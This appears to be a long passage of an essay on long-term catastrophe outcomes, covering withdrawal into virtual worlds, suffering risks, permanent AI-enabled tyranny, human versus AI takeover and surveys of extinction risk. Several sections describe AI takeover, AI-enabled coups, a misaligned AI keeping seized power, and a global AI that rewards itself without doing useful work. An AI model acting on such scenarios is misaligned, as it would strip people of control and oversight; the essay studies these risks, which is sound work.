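Turchin and Denkenberger consider reward stimulation very unlikely to cause extinction directly, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time. They think it could contribute to the collapse of civilisation by lowering birth rates, killing users and leaving others unable to look after themselves, and a collapse could later lead to extinction. They also expect the variety of possible pleasures to protect people, since most would rather live a diverse life than press a button. This argument is less reassuring about virtual worlds than about a single drug, because virtual worlds could offer all that variety in one place.

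Turchin and Denkenberger think lasting pleasure can also be good. They imagine almost immortal people with an endless supply of interesting activities, helped by brain stimulation that relieves depression and makes them more compassionate and better at solving problems. They give coffee as a present-day example of such stimulation. The stimulation should be "good enough but not too good", so that people still plan ahead and care about one another, and beyond a certain point a higher dose should feel worse. If the pleasures were slightly too strong, the same world could become a dystopia, so they want some authority to supervise the technology. They also suggest altering the brain so that people could explore new pleasures without becoming addicted.

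### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A society in the early stages of withdrawal would spend more time with screens and artificial companions and less with other people, and would have fewer children. There is some evidence of each in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that Americans socialised for an average of 35 minutes a day in 2025, down from 41 in 2015. The share who socialised at all on an average day fell from 38 to 30 percent, while time spent on games and computers rose. But games still took up only 24 minutes a day and other leisure use of computers 13, together less than 3 percent of the day, according to figures from the Bureau's survey published by PPC Land. Watching video took more than two and a half hours.

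AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, come closer to the private worlds that philosophers worry about. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. For their own study, the researchers surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

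The link with time spent in person was weak, with standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17 (0 means no relationship). Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show whether chatbots replaced time with other people or lonely people turned to chatbots. Nearly 63 percent of the original participants had dropped out by then. About a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using chatbots, which is evidence against the idea that nobody can leave.

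Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate cause from effect in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who used chatbots more for company later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use didn't predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

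Experiments are better at isolating the effect of chatbots, though they are short. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Overall, the chatbot made no difference to loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which texting another person reduced first-year students' loneliness more than a chatbot did, although the chatbot seemed to improve their mood. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), however, reports that AI companions can relieve loneliness about as well as a person can.

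An AI companion that relieves loneliness could still encourage withdrawal, because people have more reason to stay with a companion that makes them happy. Withdrawal depends on whether they give up other people and outside projects. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one young woman said she became less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and other young adults said they spent less time with friends. These accounts show that a companion can displace human relationships, but not how often this happens.

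In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) attribute between 33 and 52 percent of the decline in the US fertility rate among women aged 15 to 44 to the spread of the iPhone. From 2007 to early 2011, only the phone company AT&T sold the iPhone in the United States, so they could compare births in places with better and worse AT&T coverage. The coverage of rival companies had no such effect on births. They also find survey evidence consistent with people meeting less in person and having less sex.

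Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, is not convinced and notes that the paper hasn't yet been peer-reviewed. Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026) mentions other possible causes, including access to birth control and the cost of housing and child care. Even if Myers and Hooper are right, people can have fewer children without abandoning the outside world. The birth rate has fallen especially steeply among teenagers, many of whom may be having children later or avoiding pregnancies they don't want.

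These studies concern the first and third steps of the mechanism. The second has barely begun, since most adults still have to work for a living and so couldn't spend their lives in a virtual world.

### Miller's answer to the Fermi paradox

Nobody has observed a civilisation withdraw into virtual worlds, but the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks our failure to find aliens is a sign that many have. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why humans have never seen intelligent aliens if they are common. In a short essay, *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), Miller suggests that they became addicted to computer games.

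Miller notes that evolution gave animals desires for things that used to go along with survival and reproduction, such as sweet food and attractive partners, rather than a direct desire to leave many descendants. Technology can supply these cues without the benefits. Soft drinks are cheaper than fresh juice, and a film about exploring the galaxy is far easier to make than a starship. Miller thinks this "fitness-faking" technology improves faster than resistance to it can evolve. He calls the result the Great Temptation and suspects that most intelligent species die out gradually as they spend more on pleasure and less on their children.

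The conjecture can explain why we see no sign of other civilisations only if almost all of them withdraw. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord make this point about theories in which civilisations destroy themselves, noting that the paradox would remain if only 99 percent did so. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arise in the galaxy and each has an independent 99 percent chance of withdrawing. The chance that all of them withdraw is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Each would need a more than 99.9 percent chance of withdrawing for there to be even a 50 percent chance that they all do.

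Every group within each species would also have to lose interest in space, and the species' machines would have to stay at home. Miller writes that an intelligent species could colonise the galaxy in a few million years, so one group that kept its interest could be enough. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) raises a similar objection to the theory that aliens are deliberately hiding from us, because that theory assumes that very different cultures all behave alike.

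The absence of any sign of alien civilizations may also need little explanation. Once Sandberg, Drexler and Ord account for how little anyone knows about the origins of life and intelligence, they find it quite likely that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and perhaps in the observable universe. If so, the absence is only weak evidence about whether technological species withdraw into virtual worlds.

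### Would people who abstain inherit the world?

Miller thinks some lineages would resist virtual worlds. People differ in self-control and in how much they want children, and some of these differences are heritable. Those who avoid virtual entertainment and raise large families would leave more descendants, until "practical-minded breeders" inherited the Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger expect natural selection to favour minds that depend less on reward and more on rules, but they ask whether humanity would have enough time to adapt.

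Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, try to measure how quickly selection could raise birth rates. They take the United Nations population model and replace its assumption that fertility in low-fertility countries settles around a long-term average. In their version, the change over one generation is:

change in fertility = h² × (θ − f)

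Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average number of children in a typical child's family, and h² is the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genes. Large families contribute more children to the second average, so θ is greater than f whenever family sizes differ. Under the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, it is greater by exactly 1. With h² at 0.3, fertility therefore rises by about 0.3 children per woman in each generation. Their median forecast for the end of the century is 2.21 children per woman worldwide, compared with 1.82 without the genetic effect.

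This model has no term for a culture that keeps making small families more attractive, which is just what ever-better virtual worlds might do. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show why that matters. A group that has many children can still shrink if too many of them leave it. Ignoring people who join from outside, the group grows only if:

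daughters per woman × share of children who stay > 1

The table applies this condition to people who abstain from virtual worlds. Each entry is the size of the next generation relative to the present one.

| Daughters per woman | 50% stay | 80% stay | 90% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 2.70 |

The bottom row is the hopeful case, but Arenberg and colleagues doubt that such groups will keep having so many children. Birth rates fell in all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in each of 16 groups of women in India. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but both groups' birth rates fell by roughly 20 percent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious dropped from 57 percent in 1988 to 43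 percent in 2019. The economist Robin Hanson adds in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that selection didn't visibly reverse the long population declines of ancient Greece and Rome.

But selection would reverse the withdrawal if even one group kept abstaining and growing. Suppose 1 percent of 8 billion people abstain, each woman among them has three daughters, and half of the children stay in the group. The group would grow by half every generation and reach 8 billion in about 340 years. That delay would reduce the resources humanity could reach by less than one ten-millionth.

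Humanity could die out before the people who abstain from virtual worlds rebuild the population. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that birth rates now normal in much of the world could leave humanity so small that a disaster a larger population would survive could wipe it out. If every generation were two thirds the size of the one before, 10 billion people would become 1 million in about 700 years. Even if abstainers did rebuild the population, they might not settle the galaxies either, because a community that rejected virtual reality might also reject advanced AI and space travel.

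### What could hold everyone in place

Selection works only while people are free to stay out of virtual worlds, raise children and use the resources their descendants need. A world government could take away that freedom by limiting births or requiring everyone to grow up in a virtual world. AI systems that ran the economy might have the same effect without forcing anyone inside. If they controlled all the land and energy, the population outside would soon be unable to grow.

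Either arrangement would be a singleton, the single highest authority that Bostrom proposed as a defence against harmful competition. In *What is a Singleton?*, he also describes forms that need no ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold much the same values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another. If the shared values included contentment with virtual life, people would stay without being forced to. Even then, each new generation would have to accept those values or be designed to hold them.

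Longer lives would make withdrawal more durable but wouldn't stop selection against it. If people in virtual worlds never died, their number wouldn't fall, yet abstainers who kept having children could still outnumber them. Digital minds could speed this up, because one that wanted to explore space could copy itself instead of raising a family. Withdrawal would therefore be permanent only if an authority or a shared set of values could restrain every dissenting group, including groups that don't exist yet. Recovery would require at least one group that retains enough of its children as members, has access to resources and wants to build something outside.

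A machine authority could also fail. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a global AI system that learns to give itself the maximum reward without doing anything useful, and then stops working. The robots and medical implants it controls would probably stop or malfunction too. People who had left all the upkeep to it would be free to go outside, but might no longer know how to survive there.

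## Can survival be worse than extinction?

Many people believe that some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that the same can be true of civilisations. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The ratings concern imagined conditions, which people might find more bearable in practice, but some patients do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

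A future is worse than an empty universe if the bad in it outweighs the good. In Sotala and Gloor's simplest test, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. If the unhappy outnumber the happy, the total is negative, and it would have been better if nobody had existed. The test ignores intensity, so it can miss some bad futures. If one person's agony outweighs the mild contentment of several others, a future can be worse than an empty universe even though most people in it are happy.

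The result of the test also depends on the period considered. A century of misery might lead to a million good years, which would make it acceptable under many moral theories. Sotala and Gloor's worst case is a world in which the unhappy outnumber the happy even after counting everyone who will ever live. They consider futures with negative value the worst kind of existential catastrophe, and such futures rank lowest on any scale that sets an empty universe at zero.

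### When an s-risk is worse than nothing

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk, short for suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, instead compares the suffering with the amount the future is expected to contain, counting only suffering that people can still influence. If that expected amount were a trillion times the suffering in Earth's history, an event that added a thousand times the suffering in Earth's history would be an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition. By the essay's definition, the added suffering would be negligible, because it would raise the total by only a billionth.

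Neither definition requires the whole future to be worse than nothing. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a universe with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones, which counts as an s-risk even though only one in ten billion is unhappy. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, so one star system full of suffering minds would be enough. Conversely, if ten thousand people survived a nuclear war and lived in misery until the last of them died, their future might be worse than an empty universe without being an s-risk.

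### How vast suffering could come about

An AI system could cause suffering even if suffering were not its goal. Animals evolved to feel pain, which steers what they do, and this suggests that pain may be an efficient way to control behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of robots or software agents might therefore make them capable of suffering, but perhaps not of joy. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. Negative emotions would therefore be more useful to a superintelligence that needed obedient workers.

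The system might also run detailed simulations of people to study their psychology, or of evolution, including the suffering of wild animals. Even an AI system that wanted everyone to be happy might accept some suffering among its workers. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. A system that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design painless ones.

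How much suffering this would cause depends on which systems can suffer. Magnus Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, points out that some people have genetic conditions that seem to leave them without any pain or suffering, although their brains process as much information as anyone's. Processing information therefore can't be enough to produce suffering, so very simple programs probably don't suffer. This is weaker evidence that sophisticated workers wouldn't. The philosopher David Pearce suggests that minds could be motivated entirely by greater and lesser degrees of bliss, but an indifferent AI system would have no reason to build them that way unless doing so took no more resources.

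Conflict could also make survival worse than extinction. If one powerful agent cares about suffering and its rival doesn't, the rival can threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless it gets what it wants. Developers could give an AI system a simple backup goal, such as reducing suffering, in case its main goals turned out to be faulty. Sotala and Gloor warn that this otherwise attractive safety measure would give rival systems a reason to create suffering to coerce the first.

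People in power could also cause suffering because they enjoy it or think the victims deserve it. Romans watched condemned criminals die in the arena, and many people still want criminals to suffer severely. Advanced technology could keep a prisoner alive and in pain indefinitely. Sotala and Gloor also imagine games in which players kill thousands of conscious characters who exist only to be hurt. They think giving every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. If one in a million of 8 billion owners were a sadist, sadists would control 8,000 planets or galaxies. The risk of such cruelty is a serious problem for Yampolskiy's proposal for personal universes.

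The remaining route is an AI system whose goals nearly match human values. Yudkowsky's argument about fragile value implies that a small error could make the future worthless, but Sotala and Gloor argue that it could make the future worse than worthless. A system with completely alien goals may have little reason to create minds like ours, whereas one that aims to fill the universe with people will create astronomical numbers of them, so a mistake about how to treat them would affect them all. For example, some Victorian opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried that it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A system that learned its values from all of human history might give too much weight to such ideas. A system given a complete description of what people value might even pursue the exact opposite because of one reversed sign. Yudkowsky has suggested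 never giving an AI system such a description, so that no small error could have this result.

### Why such futures might be rare

Many people want the future to go well, and hardly anyone wants it to go badly. This is the main reason for thinking that futures worse than nothing are too unlikely to matter much, and it fits the very low odds Soares gives to dystopias. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West, who argues that people are "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, not because they want animals to suffer. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency would end the suffering.

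Carl Shulman's argument resembles Greenblatt's claim that minds created on purpose could matter far more than minds that arise as by-products, but it covers suffering as well as pleasure. If a civilisation used 1 percent of its resources for bliss and 0.01 percent for torment, and both were equally easy to produce, the bliss would outweigh the torment 100 to 1. A slight preference for kindness would therefore make the total positive. But a ruler without compassion could prevent anyone from creating the bliss, and technology that could produce extreme suffering would make threats more frightening.

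Good intentions haven't always been enough to prevent suffering. In animal farming, cheaper production has often meant worse lives for the animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay also points out that a single route is enough to produce vast suffering. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 percent. The real routes aren't independent, and nobody knows their probabilities, so this shows only that one can't dismiss the whole category just because each scenario seems far-fetched.

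If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more. But they think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain enormous amounts of it, so a typical future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

### A tyranny that doesn't end

A lasting dictatorship is easier to imagine than most s-risks because people have lived under temporary ones. Past dictators all depended on soldiers, officials and police, and all eventually died. Ord's enforced dystopia, in which some people impose a terrible system on everyone else, would have to overcome both limits.

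AI could remove the need for cooperation by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, the people most likely to try are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in established democracies. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that AI could help rulers watch and persuade people. AI systems could monitor every conversation, far more than human secret police ever could, and identify the organisers of a revolt before they had met. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes a less violent method, in which AI-generated entertainment and disinformation could keep people too distracted or misinformed to revolt.

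Hadshar thinks a small elite could gain this much power without a coup. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi that courts and legislatures developed over centuries to check people who act at human speed, and that a group with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. Elections could continue without deciding anything important.

AI may change dictatorship most by removing the chance that a better ruler will succeed the current one. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died in 1975, partly because his successors didn't want to rule as he had. A dictator who became a digital mind might never die, and could fill every important office with copies. A mortal dictator could leave power to an AI system with instructions to preserve the regime and check that every later system had the same goals.

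Even a permanent tyranny isn't necessarily worse than an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor mention research in the slums of Calcutta, where people were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son and her marriage. The research concentrated on how people judged their lives rather than how often they were in pain or afraid, so it can't settle the question. But it suggests that many people could have lives worth living under an oppressive government, especially a rich one that mostly left them alone. A tyranny is more likely to be worse than extinction if the ruler wants people to suffer, or if it creates large numbers of minds that nobody protects.

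### Would takeover by a few humans be worse than takeover by AI?

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI system that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Davidson uses the comparison to question the assumption, made in many discussions of AI risk, that keeping humans in control is the main goal. He leans toward thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

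Davidson starts by comparing how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does when nobody is watching. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. He found the AI models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most humans.

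But the humans or AI systems that would seize the world probably have worse values than average. This could reverse the comparison, because AI values are much more uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the quality of human values follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, while AI values average 70 with a standard deviation of 40. If only those below 30 try to take over, the humans who try would average about 23 and the AI systems about 9, even though AI values are better overall.

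Davidson partly rejects this model. He thinks the decision to seize power depends more on whether an agent respects laws and other people's freedom than on whether its long-term goals are good. Developers might teach an AI system to care about human welfare but fail to teach it to leave humans in charge. Its takeover would then be weak evidence about the rest of its values.

The people most likely to seize power may also be especially bad, since they would tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to act out of sadism or revenge. They may also be less competent at handling threats from other powerful agents, though they could avoid many mistakes by following AI advice. But dictators often mistreat people to stay in power, and one with complete control and unlimited wealth would have less reason to.

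How developers train AI systems could change Davidson's conclusion. He expected future systems to spend much more of their training on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward whatever works. They might develop drives to do things like finish on schedule and use resources efficiently. A universe run by systems with those drives could contain almost nothing that people value, though he thinks some training in kindness would probably also give the systems better goals.

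Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One thought the arguments made human takeover look better than AI takeover on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Another pointed out that training often gives AI systems goals their developers never intended, and that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, because almost no competent human wants human extinction. As long as people survive under a dictator, things might improve.

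A reader replied that no human has ever had absolute power. Past conquerors needed other people's help, but a conqueror who could replace everybody with more agreeable AI companions might do it. The other reader doubted this, arguing that most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other humans, whether they want to be loved or feared.

These considerations suggest that human takeover typically turns out better than AI takeover, but that its worst outcomes are worse. Most dictators would probably keep some people alive and share some of their values, while an alien AI system might leave a nearly empty universe. But a sadistic dictator could create a future far worse than an empty universe. Someone who mainly wants to preserve a chance of a good future therefore has reason to fear AI takeover more, while the reverse holds for someone who mainly wants to avoid torment. AI systems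 with nearly human values are an exception, since they could create both more happiness and more suffering than alien ones.

The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely and couldn't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself.

### Does suffering count for more than happiness?

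So far the comparison has treated happiness and suffering as equally important. Classical utilitarians do this, so they consider 10^20 happy lives as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Many people believe that preventing suffering matters more, and Sotala and Gloor describe several reasons for this asymmetry:

- Helping the worst off. An improvement matters more if it goes to someone in a terrible condition than to someone who is already doing well.
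- Nobody misses out by never existing. An unborn person isn't harmed by the absence of a happy life, but a person who exists in misery is. It is therefore more important to help a million people in pain than to create ten million happy ones.
- Some suffering is beyond compensation. No amount of enjoyment for others could make up for torture.
- Happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, which has roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism, pleasure is good only because it relieves cravings and discomfort. Perfect contentment can't be improved, and an empty universe lacks nothing.

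Giving priority to the worst off is the most moderate of these positions, because it still allows great happiness to outweigh some suffering. The idea that nobody misses out by never being born is harder to turn into a consistent theory. If creating a happy person is neutral and creating a miserable one is bad, then any large population with a few miserable members seems worse than no population at all. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that philosophers have struggled to find an acceptable version of this neutrality.

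The claim that nothing can compensate for torture gives extreme suffering unlimited weight, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any number of good lives. People don't seem to value their own lives this way, since they drive to the beach knowing there is a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash. A defender can answer that accepting a risk for one's own benefit is different from making someone else suffer so that others can be happy. The view that happiness is merely relief also awkwardly implies that painlessly destroying a joyful world would be no loss, provided nobody saw it coming.

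The effect of giving suffering extra weight is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a good future with 100 units of happiness and a 1 percent chance of a terrible one with 100 units of suffering. Otherwise the universe is empty. If each unit of suffering counts as much as w units of happiness, then:

expected value = (0.50 × 100) − w × (0.01 × 100) = 50 − w

| Weight on suffering (w) | Expected value | Compared with an empty universe |
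|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | Much better |
| 10 | 40 | Better |
| 50 | 0 | Equal |
| 100 | −50 | Worse |

At a weight of 50 on suffering, the 1 percent chance of the terrible future cancels the 50 percent chance of the good one. The necessary weight is smaller if the terrible future is larger or more intense. If it contained 5,000 units of suffering, the two chances would cancel at a weight of 1, and even a classical utilitarian would be indifferent. The necessary weight also falls if the good future contains some suffering. If it contained 1 unit of suffering along with its 100 units of happiness, a weight of about 33 would be enough.

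Althaus and Gloor call this weight a normative exchange rate. In their view, making survival more likely is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate. The ratio is 50 to 1 in the example, but they report that some prominent effective altruists put it at 1,000,000 to 1, an estimate Althaus and Gloor consider far too high. At that ratio, even someone who counts suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness should want humanity to survive. Nobody can look up the right exchange rate, so two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether survival is good.

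### What survival does to the amount of suffering

Preventing extinction raises the chance of every kind of future in which humanity survives, including the terrible ones. In the example above, suppose the remaining 49 percent is extinction with nothing after it. Halving this risk without affecting the quality of the futures that follow would raise the chance of a good future from 50 to about 74 percent, and the chance of a terrible one from 1 to about 1.5 percent. Althaus and Gloor compare this to buying more lottery tickets, most of which may be good but some of which carry astronomical suffering.

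The effect of preventing extinction depends on how people do it. Disaster shelters might save humanity but lead to a worse future than survival usually would, because survivors of a collapse could rebuild with crueller values and more intense arms races. Making the world more stable could make both survival and a good future more likely. Work on aligning AI may also do both, since a misaligned system could kill everyone and then create suffering minds for its own purposes. Sotala and Gloor recommend focusing on measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other, because people who weigh the two dangers very differently can support them.

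In *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik expects space settlement to increase total suffering. He still advises against opposing it, because many people care deeply about humanity's future in space. He recommends trying to make that future good if it happens. Althaus and Gloor likewise want people who worry most about suffering to cooperate with those who worry most about extinction.

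Survivors might also prevent suffering that would happen without them. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering caused by intelligent beings from suffering caused by natural processes. If a virus killed only humans, wild animals could go on starving and being eaten for hundreds of millions of years, with nobody to help them. Other planets may have similar animals, or civilisations that would mistreat their own digital minds. A compassionate civilisation could intervene, and a superintelligence with good values might prevent almost all such suffering within its reach.

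This argument is strongest if there is a lot of suffering elsewhere and humanity's descendants would want to stop it. If humanity is alone in the reachable universe, there is no suffering beyond Earth to prevent, and settlers could create it by taking animals with them or simulating whole ecosystems. Humanity's descendants would also need to care about minds very unlike their own. People's treatment of farm animals gives little reason to assume that they would, although those animals can't protest and the people who eat them rarely see how they live.

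## How likely and how lasting is each outcome?

An outcome's badness is how much would be lost if it happened. Its expected loss is its badness multiplied by its probability, so ranking outcomes by expected loss can reverse their ranking by badness. In the invented example below, a loss of 100 is the whole difference between the best feasible future and an empty universe.

| Outcome | Loss if it happens | Probability | Expected loss |
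|---|---|---|---|
| Vast suffering | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Extinction with nothing after it | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Value loss under human rule | 60 | 40% | 24 |

The worst outcome, vast suffering, has the smallest expected loss, and the mildest has the largest. But if the chance of vast suffering were 5 percent rather than 0.1 percent, its expected loss would be 25 and it would rank first instead of last. Nobody can rule out an error of that size in such an uncertain probability, so a ranking by expected loss is no more reliable than the estimates used to calculate it.

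### One question about death and disempowerment

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that the project added two questions in 2022 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One covered such outcomes caused by any future advances in AI. The other, given in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, covered only those caused by human inability to control AI systems.

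A researcher who answers 10 percent may mean 9 percent for death and 1 percent for disempowerment, or the reverse. The difference may hardly matter on an unbounded view, but it matters a lot to someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results, from a survey that researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 10 percent responded. The median answer to the question about any AI advances was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

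Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the question was framed. Another common worry is that people already alarmed about AI are more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. People who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and Grace calls them rough estimates.

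Wording can change such answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Given the 56-year gap between answers to similar questions, nobody should guess how researchers would divide their 10 percent between death and disempowerment without asking them.

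Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked the audience almost the same question before an event at Harvard, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 percent, others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

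In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their estimate was 10 percent, twice the median answer of the researchers in the 2023 survey. This adds little evidence because, as Kauk notes, their answers probably reflect published polls in their training data.

AI Impacts also asks researchers to divide their confidence among five levels of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2022, the average respondent gave 14 percent to "extremely bad" and 17 percent to "on balance bad". The answers don't show how much value researchers expect humanity to miss, because a common-sense utopia would presumably count as extremely good even though, on some views, it achieves less than 1 percent of the value that is possible.

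### Estimates that separate the outcomes

Some AI researchers have given figures for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

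*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a lower figure from an earlier forecasting tournament, which put the risk of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent.

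Subtracting these figures from the survey's 10 percent wouldn't give the chance of disempowerment, because they come from different people and cover different periods. They also don't distinguish extinction that leaves nothing behind from replacement by AI. For example, if terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone, AI would have caused the extinction, but an AI civilisation might not follow.

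*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, separated catastrophes by cause. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how likely each of several scenarios was, assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. The scenarios included takeover by a single superintelligence, takeover by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual loss of control as AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure, war, and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Even if they had agreed, the results wouldn't show how likely each final state was, because a war or a takeover could end in death or in survival.

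Paul Christiano came closer to separating the final states in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He gave a set of personal probabilities for what would follow the development of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete:

| Christiano's category | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war | 9% |
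| People irreversibly damage the future in some other way | 15% |
| Total chance of an irreversibly damaged future | 46% |

The total is 46 percent (22 + 9 + 15), because the 11 percent is part of the 22. Outcomes in which most humans die account for 20 of the 46 percentage points. Most humans survive in the other 26, made up of 11 points of takeover and 15 points of other damage, so Christiano assigned more than half of the probability of catastrophe to outcomes that most people survive. His "probability of doom" is 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on whether "doom" means the death of most humans, AI takeover or any of these catastrophes.

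Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and were precise to only about half a significant figure. His categories don't separate the final states cleanly, since "most humans die" includes disasters with many survivors. His 15 percent estimate combines permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, so it might include tyranny, value loss and virtual withdrawal in unknown proportions.

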